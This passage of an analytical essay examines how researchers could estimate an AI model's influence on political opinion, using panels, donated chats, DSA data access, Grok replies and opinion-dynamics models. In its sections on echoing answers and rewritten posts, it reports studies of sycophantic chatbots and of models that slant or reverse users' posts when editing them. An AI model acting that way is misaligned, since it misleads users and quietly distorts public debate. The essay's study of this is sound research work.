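Survey estimates of how many Americans use AI for political information in 2026 vary widely with the question asked. Princeton CITP cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 percent of adults had used AI for election-related information. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 15 percent of 1,892 registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 39 percent of Americans had used AI to understand politics "at least rarely". In such figures,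 someone who asked once counts the same as someone who asks every day. The figures may also leave out AI summaries on search pages, which 65 percent of Americans encounter at least sometimes.

National surveys can't show which members of an opinion panel use the assistant, so the panel needs its own questions. In every wave, the analyst should ask panel members which assistant they used, how often, in which language and on which of the surveyed topics, and whether AI summaries appeared in their searches. They will still remember exchanges poorly if those exchanges didn't feel political.

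### Donated conversations and company figures

Conversation histories record what people asked an assistant and the replies they received. People who use an assistant while logged in may have a history they can donate to researchers. Questions asked without logging in usually leave no record to donate.

WildChat is a large collection of conversations that the Allen Institute for AI gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT and keeping the conversations of users who consented. Bisbee and colleagues analysed about 838,000 of its English-language conversations. After examining several hundred thousand, they had found 39 users who explicitly called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative. The free interface attracted people who wanted to experiment with the technology, and people may write differently when they know that researchers will read their conversations. WildChat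 therefore can't show what share of the public asks about politics.

It is more useful for checking whether answers depend on users. The researchers scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording in 7,674 political conversations, from −1 for liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to +1 for conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one unit higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 higher on average, and controlling for the topic made almost no difference. This suggests that ChatGPT also adapts somewhat to users outside staged arguments. But repeating a user's term is weaker evidence of adaptation than agreeing with their opinion, and the 0.32 can't be read as a shift in stance on the scale from 0 to 1.

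For an influence estimate, the ideal people to donate their conversations would be members of the opinion panel. The analyst could then match each person's conversations to their belief trajectory and score the answers they received. People who agree to donate may differ from those who refuse, but the analyst can at least compare the two groups' earlier survey answers.

Company reports cover far more people but in far less detail. OpenAI's September 2025 analysis found that 70 percent of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. Kirgis and colleagues note that independent evaluators must take such reports at face value. National usage totals also don't show whether the people whose opinions changed used the assistant.

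Commercial panels can add data on when people ask about politics. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* estimates that in August people sent an average of about 650,000 prompts a week about Republicans or Democrats, compared with 40,000 about the midterm elections. Between 70 and 85 percent of the people asking about these subjects used ChatGPT. If those vendor figures are roughly right, a search for the word "midterms" would miss most of the political exposure.

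### Access under European law

European researchers will soon have a legal way to get some of the missing data. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The additional obligations apply from January 2027, so as of December 2026 researchers can prepare requests under this designation but can't yet enforce them.

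*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains the two kinds of data access that Article 40 of the Act gives researchers. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to detect and understand systemic risks, or to judge whether a company's measures against them are adequate. Those risks include effects on elections and civic discourse, so a study of an assistant's influence on voters has a good claim to qualify. Article 40(12) is also open to researchers who haven't been vetted, but it covers only data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. That excludes private conversations, so the provision is unlikely to help much with measuring exposure.

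It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the access covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service", and the designation rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision doesn't separate the functions, and that chat is arguably a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right. Until the coverage is clear, requests for data on ordinary chats may meet resistance.

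A modest request would probably have the best chance. Weekly counts of conversations by country, language and topic, with and without web search, would be enough to measure national exposure without names or full transcripts. Researchers could score a sample of answers to measure their stance. Linking the data to individual trajectories would still require panel members' consent. The designation also gives no access to other companies' assistants or to American users' conversations.

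### Grok's public replies

Users of the social network X can tag the assistant Grok under a post and get a public reply, so an outsider can see who asked, when, about what, and what Grok answered. The news site Indicator reports that Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 447,083 posts between March and September 2025 that tagged Grok to request a fact check of another post. When they include other ways of asking, they estimate almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, another AI tool on X. That was 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two tools, which implies about 18 million interactions in total.

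With these records, an analyst can score the replies people received, rather than replies to test questions, and follow the same users' later posts. Grok on X is the nearest thing to an assistant with open logs. But the exposure data cover only the people who asked. They don't show who else read the replies, or what X users may have discussed with Grok in private. Some requests are also jokes, and a person who tags Grok under an opponent's post may want support in an argument rather than information.

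In another working paper that Indicator describes, Zhou and Hou found that activity in Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking system, fell below its projected trend after Grok's launch. Grok's replies may have partly replaced notes that would have made the same points. If so, Grok's counterfactual shift is smaller than its influence weight suggests.

### How errors in exposure change the estimate

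The effect of a wrong exposure figure depends on whether the analyst has group averages or individual records. Suppose a national average moves 1 percent of the way to the assistant's stance in one round, the assistant alone caused the change, and users and non-users started equally far from that stance. If 8 percent of people use the assistant, the users' average weight b is 0.01/0.08 = 0.125. If 40 percent use it, b is 0.025. The range in the American surveys is therefore enough to change b by a factor of five. The direct effect on the national average is 1 percent of the distance in both cases, so an analyst who wants only that figure doesn't need to know how many people use the assistant.

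With individual records, the usual error is putting people in the wrong group. Take a panel of 1,000 people who all start 0.5 below the assistant's stance. 13 percent of them use the assistant, as in the UK survey. Users give its stance a weight b of 0.1, so each moves 0.05 toward it, and nobody else moves. Suppose that 26 of the 130 users forget and report no use, while 44 of the 870 non-users wrongly report some.

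| Survey answer | People | Actual users among them | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the assistant | 148 | 104 | 0.035 |
| Did not use it | 852 | 26 | 0.002 |

The difference between the groups is about 0.034, and dividing it by the starting distance of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.067 instead of 0.1. In general, the analyst recovers

b × (share of actual users among those who report use − share of actual users among those who don't),

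which here is 0.1 × (0.703 − 0.031). As with noise in surveyed opinions, a larger sample doesn't remove the error.

The error grows when exposure is rare, as it will be for most single topics. If only 20 people in the panel asked the assistant about the question, and people misreport at the same rates, then 16 of them and 49 non-users report use. The estimated weight drops to 0.024, less than a quarter of the true value.

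These calculations assume that misreporting is unrelated to changes of opinion. If they are related, the estimate can also be too high. Suppose the assistant has no influence, but the 44 people who wrongly report using it follow the news closely, and the news shifted each of their opinions by 0.05. The average opinion in the group that reports use then shifts by 0.015, and the analyst estimates a weight of 0.03 although the true weight is zero.

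An analyst can correct the simpler kind of error if a few hundred panel members donate their histories. The analyst compares what these people reported with what they did, estimates the two shares in the formula, and divides the raw estimate by the difference between them. In the first panel, dividing 0.067 by 0.67 recovers 0.1. The correction assumes that donors misreport at the same rates as everyone else, but people who know they will hand over their history may answer the survey more carefully.

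## When the assistant's answers depend on its users

Most of the estimators so far treat the assistant as a source with a fixed opinion. But an assistant may adapt its answer to the person asking, rewrite the posts people send each other, or learn its opinions from the public. Some of its influence then passes through people's own opinions, and a regression can misattribute that influence to the users themselves or to their friends.

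### Answers that echo the user

Suppose the assistant's answer is a mixture of the user's own view and a default stance s, which is what a user it knows nothing about would hear. Write e for the share that comes from the user's view:

z(t) = e x(t) + (1 − e)s.

If the user gives the assistant a weight of b and keeps the rest, their next opinion is

x(t+1) = (1 − b)x(t) + bz(t) = [1 − b(1 − e)]x(t) + b(1 − e)s.

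With a self-weight of 0.8, an assistant weight of 0.2 and answers that are three-quarters the user's own view, the update is 0.95x(t) + 0.05s. Someone with a self-weight of 0.95 and an assistant weight of 0.05, whose assistant tells everybody s, has the same trajectory. So does someone who weights themselves and the assistant equally, at 0.5 each, and gets answers that are nine-tenths their own view. The trajectory determines only the product b(1 − e), which is 0.05 here, so the assistant weight b could be anything from 0.05 to 1.

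In this simple case, an analyst who has the answers the user received can calculate b correctly. Suppose the user is at 0.4 and the default stance is 1. The answer is then 0.55, and the user moves to 0.43. Dividing this move of 0.03 by the user's distance from the answer gives the correct b of 0.2, but dividing it by the distance from the default stance gives only 0.05. An analyst without the answers can estimate e from test accounts with contrasting views and divide 0.05 by 1 − e, but this magnifies any error in e. If the estimate of e is 0.65 instead of the true 0.75, b comes out as 0.14, and if it is 0.85, b comes out as 0.33.

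If the user would otherwise have kept the assistant's weight on their own belief, 0.05 describes the assistant's effect well enough. But if they would have given that weight to a newspaper at 1, they would have moved to 0.52, so the assistant left their belief 0.09 lower than it would have been. The fitted model shows a slight pull towards 1, even though the counterfactual shift is away from 1.

An echo can also look like stubbornness, the weight a person gives their innate opinion. Suppose a person's next opinion is a weighted average of their innate opinion (0.1), their current opinion (0.4), their friends' opinion (0.3) and the assistant's answer (0.2). The person starts at their innate opinion of 0, and their friends stay at 1. If the assistant repeats the person's current opinion, the person settles at 0.75. They would also settle there without the assistant if they divided its weight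 among the other three in proportion, so the echo only slows them down. If the assistant instead remembers the person's starting opinion and keeps repeating it, the person settles at 0.5, and a regression fits the record perfectly with a stubbornness of 0.3 and no assistant.

This can happen to people who don't want to be flattered. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and gets back examples chosen to fit it. If the user treats the examples as ordinary evidence, they are exactly as likely to choose each hypothesis afterwards as before. An unbiased chatbot might have corrected them, but a belief trajectory shows only that their beliefs didn't change.

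Even complete logs may not be enough to estimate the assistant's influence if the user also has an innate opinion unknown to the analyst. When the assistant always adapts in the same way and its default stance is constant, each answer is an exact function of the user's current opinion. The regression then can't separate the effect of the answer from the user's tendency to keep that opinion. Engineers have the same problem with machines under automatic control. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) notes that identification isn't feasible when the feedback is constant and there is no external disturbance.

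The usual solution is to use a signal from outside the loop. *Non-Asymptotic State-Space Identification of Closed-Loop Stochastic Linear Systems using Instrumental Variables* (2023) writes the controller's input as a response to the system's state plus such a signal, which can be noise. The random variation in an assistant's answers could serve as this signal, but only if the analyst has the answers. A change in the feedback rule can also help. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) uses feedback that varies over time to separate a system's own dynamics from its response to control. If an update to the assistant lowered e from 0.75 to 0.25, the user's apparent self-weight would fall from 0.95 to 0.85. Dividing this fall of 0.10 by the change of 0.5 in e gives the correct b of 0.2.

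### How much real users are entrenched

The best evidence on how people respond to such answers comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants. Participants read about a decision, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy, and said which way they were leaning. Some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed before or during the study, 82.3 percent expected the AI to move them further apart.

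The echo model is consistent with this result. Two users with the same default stance move closer together whenever e is below 1, by 5 percent of the gap per round in the example above. They could move apart only if the answers were more extreme than the users. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be more sycophantic, the 29-point difference grew to 59 points and choices converged less, but still didn't diverge compared with no chat.

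They suggest that people who expect an AI to take their side allow for it and respond to the remaining information. If so, b can change for the same user, depending on whether they know how far the answers lean their way. The echo share e varies too. Kelley and Riedl found in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) that even basic demographic information made models more open to users' opinions in debates. The experiment covered 30 kinds of decision, many of them economic, and recorded a single choice after each chat, so it can't show whether months of agreeable answers entrench a political opinion.

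The available evidence on whole groups comes from simulation. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) reports 50,000 simulated group discussions on 50 controversial statements, with language models playing the people. The simulated people rated each statement on a five-point scale over several rounds, and in most settings they also heard from an AI told to agree, disagree or stay neutral. In mixed groups, a neutral AI with no information about the user changed average ratings by 0.069 points compared with discussions without AI. A disagreeing AI changed them by 0.123 points, or by 0.211 if it had the user's profile. In groups of similar people, the neutral AI's effect rose to 0.123 points.

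Grisold and Schneider present these results as a source of hypotheses to test on people. One is that the same assistant has more influence in a uniform group than in a mixed one. If so, a value of b estimated in one population would not apply to another. The figures can't be converted into influence weights because they are average absolute differences, which don't show direction and would be above zero even if the discussions differed only by chance.

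### An assistant that rewrites or explains posts

An assistant can also influence people who never use it, through what their friends write with it. Tsirtsis and colleagues found an editing bias in a Google model, and the same bias in the eight other language models they tested, with few exceptions across 13 contested topics. They used classifiers to score the opinion in each human-written text and in its edited version from 0 to 1.

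Their main analysis leaves out edits that reversed a post's stance, on the grounds that few people would publish them. Such reversals were common on some topics. By the classifiers' scores, a small Gemma model turned 61 percent of posts against feminism into posts in favour, and less than 1 percent the other way. The figures for a GPT-5.6 model were 19 percent and 1 percent. The classifiers were right about 87 percent of the time on the original posts, so some of these reversals may be scoring errors, but errors alone are unlikely to explain why reversals were so much more common in one direction.

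A model's stated opinion is a poor guide to how it edits posts. Across models and topics, stated opinion and editing bias correlated at only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion but tended to edit posts against it. An analyst who took z from an ordinary audit of stated opinions could therefore get even the direction of the editing effect wrong.

In the linear version of their model, an edit turns an opinion x into mx + (1 − m)z, where m is the share of the original opinion that survives and z is the neutral point. If edits turn posts at 0.2 into posts at 0.36, and posts at 0.8 into posts at 0.84, then m is 0.8 and z is 1. Putting the edited opinions into the Friedkin-Johnsen model gives

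xᵢ(t+1) = λxᵢ(0) + (1 − λ)m Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + (1 − λ)(1 − m)z.

The last term is the "invisible neighbor" from the opening section. With a stubbornness of 0.3 and m = 0.8, a person's next opinion gives a weight of 0.3 to their innate opinion, 0.56 to their friends' opinions and 0.14 to the neutral point. Someone who reads only unedited posts, but directly consults an assistant whose opinion is z and gives it a weight of 0.14, has the same trajectory. Opinions alone can't show whether the assistant influenced a person in conversation or through friends' posts. A survey of who uses the assistant could mislead, because the people who use it to write are not necessarily the people whose opinions it changes.

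The estimate also depends on whether the analyst records what people think or what they post. The table shows the same example for three kinds of record, assuming the analyst knows z and has each person's innate opinion from an earlier survey.

| Opinions recorded | Share of innate opinion | Share of friends | Share of assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's private opinions | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
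| The person's private opinions and friends' edited posts | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Everyone's edited posts | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.20 |

In the middle row, the assistant's estimated effect disappears because the friends' posts already contain its influence. A study that surveys people and collects the posts they read would find that friends are persuasive and would detect no effect from the assistant.

Repeated exchange can then amplify the bias. In this example, the multiplier from the opening section is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. If innate opinions average 0.4, one pass of editing adds 0.12, and the settled average is 0.19 higher than it would otherwise have been. Tsirtsis and colleagues show that the final shift exceeds the one-pass bias whenever m(1 − λ) > λ.

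The multiplier is largest when editing is weakest, so a large multiplier can accompany a small shift. With a stubbornness of 0.1 and edits that move posts 1 percent of the way to z, the multiplier is about 8.3, but average opinion in the example would rise by only 0.05. The multiplier cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 9 for a stubbornness of 0.1 and 2.3 for 0.3. The linear model would therefore produce a multiplier close to the 8.9 in the paper's simulations only if the population had very little stubbornness. Those simulations used non-linear edits, and the shifts were greatest when innate opinions were almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority.

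The simulations assume that people who use the AI always publish its version. An experiment makes this assumption more plausible. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions and then edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed the AI's text 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 percent of cases.

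But the study also found a distortion that the linear model leaves out. When AI had helped writers, readers rated them as more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration. If edits push both sides outwards, m is above 1 and the neutral point's weight is negative. With m = 1.1 and a stubbornness of 0.3, for example, friends would have a share of 0.77 and the assistant −0.07. A regression restricted to non-negative weights can't produce that negative share. Röttger and colleagues also found that readers trusted AI-assisted writers more when the AI distorted more. Editing may therefore change both the opinion readers see and the weight they give the friend who wrote it, and an analyst would see only that the friend was unusually influential.

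An assistant can also change how people understand a post without altering its text. On X, Grok adds context for readers through the "Explain this post" feature. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the feature's published prompt on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, which produced 1,170 claims. Grok's claims supported the post's stance more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice, with an estimated difference of 24 percentage points.

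The researchers traced most of this bias to one guideline in the prompt, to provide insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant. A company can therefore change the effective z by editing one line of the prompt, without releasing a new model that outsiders could notice. The audit covers one topic and posts from 2016, and it measured Grok's claims, not how readers understood the posts afterwards.

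### An assistant that learns from the public

The model by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, in which the assistant averages the population's beliefs, consists of two equations:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − bᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + bᵢz(t),

z(t+1) = ρz(t) + (1 − ρ) Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ(t).

The training weight αⱼ is the share of person j's beliefs in the data the assistant learns from, and a low ρ means that it updates quickly. Suppose first that the assistant is always fully up to date, so that z(t) is simply the weighted average of current opinions. The equations then reduce to

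xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ [(1 − bᵢ)wᵢⱼ + bᵢαⱼ] xⱼ(t),

which is an ordinary DeGroot model with different weights.

In a group of four, one person might give a weight of 0.7 to their own opinion and 0.3 to a friend's. They then start using an assistant that repeats the group's average, giving it 0.2 and reducing the other two weights by a fifth. Their weights on the four people's opinions become 0.61 on their own, 0.29 on the friend's and 0.05 on each of the other two. Someone who has never used an assistant, but listens a little to two acquaintances, could have the same weights. Auditing the assistant's stance every round wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because that stance is an average of opinions already in the regression.

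These weights fit any b from 0 to 0.2. An assistant weight above 0.2 would by itself give each acquaintance more than 0.05, the smallest of the weights. If the analyst knows that the person has no contact with the other two, directly or through any other channel, then b must be 0.2. But in a population of a million, the same assistant adds only 0.2 millionths to each weight, which no regression could detect. The analyst could recover the 0.2 by adding average opinion as a single regressor, but people who follow opinion polls would produce the same coefficient.

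The full model has a delay because the assistant's output reflects opinions from earlier rounds. With perfect data from every round, a researcher could detect that people respond to old averages of opinion. But people also read old posts, which could produce the same pattern, and surveys that skip rounds would make it harder to distinguish responses to old averages from responses to current ones.

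The assistant can still change the consensus the group reaches. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues study a majority and a minority whose members mostly talk among themselves. In the example below, the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are five times as likely to connect within their group as across groups. The majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, so the average is 0.67. Without an assistant, the consensus is 0.76, because the majority's share of influence is larger than its share of the population. The table shows the consensus from their formula when everyone gives the assistant a weight of 0.2 and ρ is 0.8.

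| Majority's share of the training weight | Consensus |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 |

The same b can therefore move opinion up or down depending on the training data, which outsiders rarely know. If both groups rely on the assistant equally and the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving the majority a share above 0.8 in the training data always moves the consensus further from the simple average than having no assistant. The researchers also find that favouring the minority doesn't reliably fix this. When people rely on the assistant only lightly, favouring the minority helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high levels.

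The main theorem concerns how quickly the assistant updates. It considers training weights that bring the consensus closer to the simple average across a whole range of segregation levels and for every pattern of reliance on the assistant. When ρ is below a threshold, meaning that the assistant updates quickly, the set of such weights has zero measure, so a developer has no range of them to choose from. Above the threshold, such a range exists. A fast assistant keeps learning from opinions that segregation and its own earlier answers have already distorted. In the example with a majority share of two-thirds, the consensus is 0.67 when ρ is 0.98. When ρ is 0.1, it is 0.72, which is most of the way from the simple average back to the consensus without an assistant.

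Slow updating also makes the assistant easier to measure. With ρ = 0.98, it keeps 82 percent of its starting stance after ten rounds, so a short study can treat its opinion as almost fixed. But that stance began as an average of the public's views, and survey noise also produces a pull towards average opinion.

Each of the same researchers' local sources learns about one topic from the group with first-hand information on it, and that group also relies on the source most. A single global assistant has to use the same training weights for both topics, so weights that suit one group's expertise neglect the other's. Local sources should also be easier to find in the data. In a population of 10,000, a source that learns from 100 people and has a weight of 0.2 adds 0.002 to the weight on each of them, a hundred times more than if it learned from everyone. The analyst would still need other evidence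 to show that people heard from those 100 through the source rather than in person.

Some systems learn each user's opinion separately. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) models a platform that predicts what each person thinks, shows them matching content, and retrains on what they say after talking to others. In this model, people's opinions move closer together even though the content matches their predicted views, because the platform repeats opinions that friends have already influenced, and these gradually displace the innate ones.

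Without the platform, two people who hear only each other, with innate opinions of 0 and 1 and a stubbornness of 0.5 each, settle at 0.33 and 0.67. If the platform's predictions make up half of the opinion each person brings to every new round of discussion, the two settle at 0.40 and 0.60. An analyst who left out the platform would underestimate their stubbornness, at 0.33 instead of 0.5, whereas ignoring an assistant that keeps repeating a user's first opinion would lead the analyst to overestimate it. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner also show that when the platform extends its predictions to people whose opinions it hasn't observed, it can carry influence between people who have no connection, which would appear as a link between them in a fitted network.

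## Telling the assistant apart from news, trends and self-selection

Even if an assistant gives everyone the same answer, opinions can move towards its stance for reasons unrelated to it. The news may push people in the same direction, or the people who start using the assistant may already have been moving that way. An analyst can attribute all of this movement to the assistant and still have a model that fits the data well.

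### When the stance is unknown

Suppose average opinion starts at 0.50 and begins to rise. It could be responding weakly to a source far above 0.50 or more strongly to one just above it.

| Rounds | Weight 0.01, stance 1.0 | Weight 0.05, stance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5050 | 0.5050 |
| 4 | 0.5197 | 0.5185 |
| 20 | 0.591 | 0.564 |

After four rounds, the two averages differ by about 0.12 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people on an evenly divided yes-or-no question has a standard error of 1.6 points, nearly 14 times the gap. The poll would need about 750,000 respondents for the gap to reach two standard errors.

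The two cases look alike early on because the first step is b(z − x), which is 0.005 in both, and early movement reveals little beyond that product. No stance can exceed 1, so the weight must be at least 0.01, but a stance of 0.51 would imply a weight of 0.5. By round 20 the two cases differ by 2.7 points, which good polling could detect if nothing else moved opinion in the meantime.

An audit can establish the assistant's stance, but not which source influenced the opinions in the poll. Even if the audit finds that the assistant's stance is 1.0, the right-hand column could describe a population that ignores the assistant and gives a weight of 0.05 to a newspaper whose stance is 0.6.

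### News that reaches people through the assistant

If the analyst also tracks the newspaper's position, a regression can normally separate the two sources. It can't if they always move together, as they may when an assistant searches the news and summarises what it finds. Let v(t) be the position of the news and n the weight a person gives it directly:

x(t+1) = (1 − b − n)x(t) + bz(t) + nv(t).

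If the assistant repeats the news, z(t) equals v(t) and the last two terms become (b + n)v(t). The data then determine only the sum b + n. A sum of 0.10 could describe a person who reads only the newspaper, a person who hears the news only from the assistant, or anyone in between.

Real summaries will not match the news exactly, but a close match still makes it hard to separate the assistant's effect from that of the news. If their positions have a correlation of 0.95, the analyst needs about ten times as many observations for the same precision as if they were uncorrelated, and at 0.99 about fifty times as many. The informative dates are those on which the assistant's position differs from that of the news, for instance because it refuses to discuss a story or doesn't yet have information about it.

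Whether news relayed by the assistant counts as its influence depends on how the analyst defines influence. Suppose a person's belief is at 0.40 and they give the assistant a weight of 0.1. If the news is at 0.70 and the assistant's summary is at 0.75, the person's belief rises by 0.035. Of this, 0.030 comes from the news and 0.005 from the slant the summary adds.

If influence means the weight a person gives a source, the whole 0.035 shift is due to the assistant, because the person heard the news there. Under a counterfactual definition, the assistant's influence is only 0.005 for someone who would otherwise have read the newspaper and given it the same weight, but the full 0.035 for someone who would have skipped the news.

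Survey data suggest that most people who get news from an assistant also have other sources. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 15 percent of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, but only 1 percent preferred to get it that way. People who get news from assistants would therefore probably have heard much of it anyway.

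### The reflection problem

People in the same group tend to think alike, and the economist Charles Manski asked whether data on their behaviour can show that they influence one another. He called this the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) and explained the name in a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006). Someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together, but knows nothing about optics, can't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

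The algebra is short. Suppose a person's opinion depends on the average opinion of their group, m, on the group's average background, q̄ (years of education, say), and on their own background, qᵢ:

xᵢ = a + pm + cq̄ + hqᵢ + noise.

Here p is the influence of other people's opinions, and c is the effect of being among people with a certain background, whatever they think. Averaging the equation over the group gives m = a + pm + (c + h)q̄, so

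m = [a + (c + h)q̄] / (1 − p).

The group's average opinion is an exact function of its average background, and including it in the regression adds no information. Substituting it back gives

xᵢ = a/(1 − p) + [(c + ph)/(1 − p)]q̄ + hqᵢ + noise.

The data determine h and the combined coefficient on q̄, but not p and c separately. If h and the combined coefficient are both 0.5, people could be following their group's opinion (p = 0.5, c = 0) or ignoring it (p = 0, c = 0.5). If group members also share an environment that the analyst hasn't measured, such as the same local news, their resemblance can't be attributed with certainty even to p and c together.

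When an assistant learns from its users, seeing their views change together isn't enough to tell which influenced the other. If both become more favourable to nuclear power, the assistant may have persuaded the users, its developer may have retrained it on what they wrote, or a rise in electricity prices may have shifted both.

The analyst also has to know which group influences each person. In an earlier version of the paper, Manski (1991) proves that a researcher who doesn't know how people form their reference groups can't learn this from behaviour, or even establish that social influence exists. Suppose one analyst assumes that people follow others of the same age who use the same assistant, and controls only for age. The data will always be consistent with group opinion entirely determining individual opinion. Another analyst assumes that people follow everyone who uses the same assistant,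 and controls for both age and use. If opinion varies linearly with age and use, the same data will be consistent with no group influence.

Averaging models avoid some of this circularity because people in them respond to the previous round's opinions. While opinions are still changing, the previous round's average is not an exact function of current backgrounds. But this helps only if influence takes one round to act, and researchers usually have to guess how long a round is.

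### Homophily and contagion

Friends can seem to influence each other when they don't, because people choose friends who resemble them. Sociologists call this tendency homophily and call influence that spreads between people contagion. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that observation alone can't separate the two when the resemblance involves an unmeasured trait.

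In one of their examples, Ian and Joey became friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the thrill-seeking behind it also makes them likely to jump off bridges. The argument has three steps:

1. Joey's past behaviour is evidence of how much Joey likes thrills.
2. Because the two are friends, Joey's taste for thrills is evidence of Ian's.
3. Ian's taste affects what Ian does next.

Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if Ian pays no attention to Joey. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't remove this association, because that behaviour is an imperfect measure of the taste. Assuming that all the relationships are linear doesn't remove it either.

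Shalizi and Thomas also simulated 400 people who never influenced one another. Each had a hidden trait and tended to name a friend with a similar one, and opinions rose faster in people with more of the trait. The researchers then regressed each person's opinion on earlier opinions, including those of friends, and repeated the exercise 5,000 times. The coefficient on the named friend's latest opinion was negative in 4,010 runs, although the true influence was zero.

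A popular check did no better. It compares the two directions of a one-sided friendship, assuming that real influence should be stronger from the person named as a friend to the person who named them. The simulation had no influence in either direction, yet the difference between the two directions had the same sign in about 77 percent of runs.

Self-selection can bias estimates of an assistant's influence, as it can for a friend's. Suppose an interest in technology makes people quicker to adopt an assistant and to warm to self-driving cars. Users' opinions of the cars will then improve faster than non-users', and if the assistant is favourable too, a regression will give it a positive weight even if it has no influence. Users' opinions will resemble the assistant's more closely still if people pick the assistant whose answers they find most agreeable.

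A shared environment can have the same effect without any such choice. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats it as a separate source of confounding, because people with ties to each other often experience the same events. For example, a company that buys an assistant for its staff may be in an industry where everyone reads the same trade press.

Measuring the hidden trait would solve the problem, and Shalizi and Thomas show that it is enough to measure either the part that affects opinions or the part that affects who is connected to whom (here, who adopts the assistant). They also suggest dividing people at random into two halves and testing whether one half's past opinions predict the other's. This test can detect influence between people, though with little statistical power. It can't detect an assistant's influence in the same way, because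 the assistant belongs to neither half.

A more useful approach they describe compares the apparent influence of a person's friend with that of someone who resembles the person just as much but can't have influenced them. For an assistant, the comparison group could be people who use it only for programming. If their political opinions drift as fast as those of people who ask it about politics, selection is the more likely explanation.

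### Users who were already changing their minds

Suppose the assistant's stance is 1 and everyone ignores it. A panel records average opinions in five waves, and some members start using the assistant just after wave 3.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Wave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who adopt the assistant | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| People who don't | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

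Adopters respond to the news four times as strongly as everyone else, and there was a lot of news just before wave 5. An analyst whose panel began at wave 3 would see adopters rise by 0.16 and the others by 0.04. The extra 0.12 is 23 percent of the adopters' distance from the assistant's stance, which would look like strong influence by the assistant.

Adopters were already moving faster than non-adopters in waves 1 and 2, widening the gap between the groups by 0.03 per wave. Subtracting this trend removes only 0.06 of the 0.12 error. The other 0.06 comes from the burst of news.

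Self-selection can also lead to underestimates of an assistant's influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) points out that users who bring up politics themselves are probably the most politically engaged, and that such people's views are usually the hardest to change. Comparing them with everyone else could make an assistant look less influential than it is.

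The effects may be small. In the same field experiment, a chatbot that argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever it had an opening moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.25, that is 0.0085 on the scale from 0 to 1. If users' opinions were drifting 0.001 per week faster than non-users' opinions, the difference after eight weeks would be 0.008, even with no influence from the chatbot. Randomly assigning people to use an assistant would remove such differences, but an analyst with only observed trajectories has to correct for them.

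The best evidence on how well such corrections work comes from Facebook. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) used an experiment that randomly hid some posts in which a user's friends had shared a link. This gave the true effect of seeing a friend's post on the user's own sharing. They then replaced the control group with people who hadn't seen the posts for reasons unrelated to the experiment, and tested whether statistical adjustment could recover the same effect.

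Without adjustment, the estimate was 320 percent too high, or 4.2 times the true effect. Adjusting for demographic variables barely improved it. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91 percent of the bias, which would leave an estimate of about 1.3 times the true effect. A model with more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97 percent of the bias.

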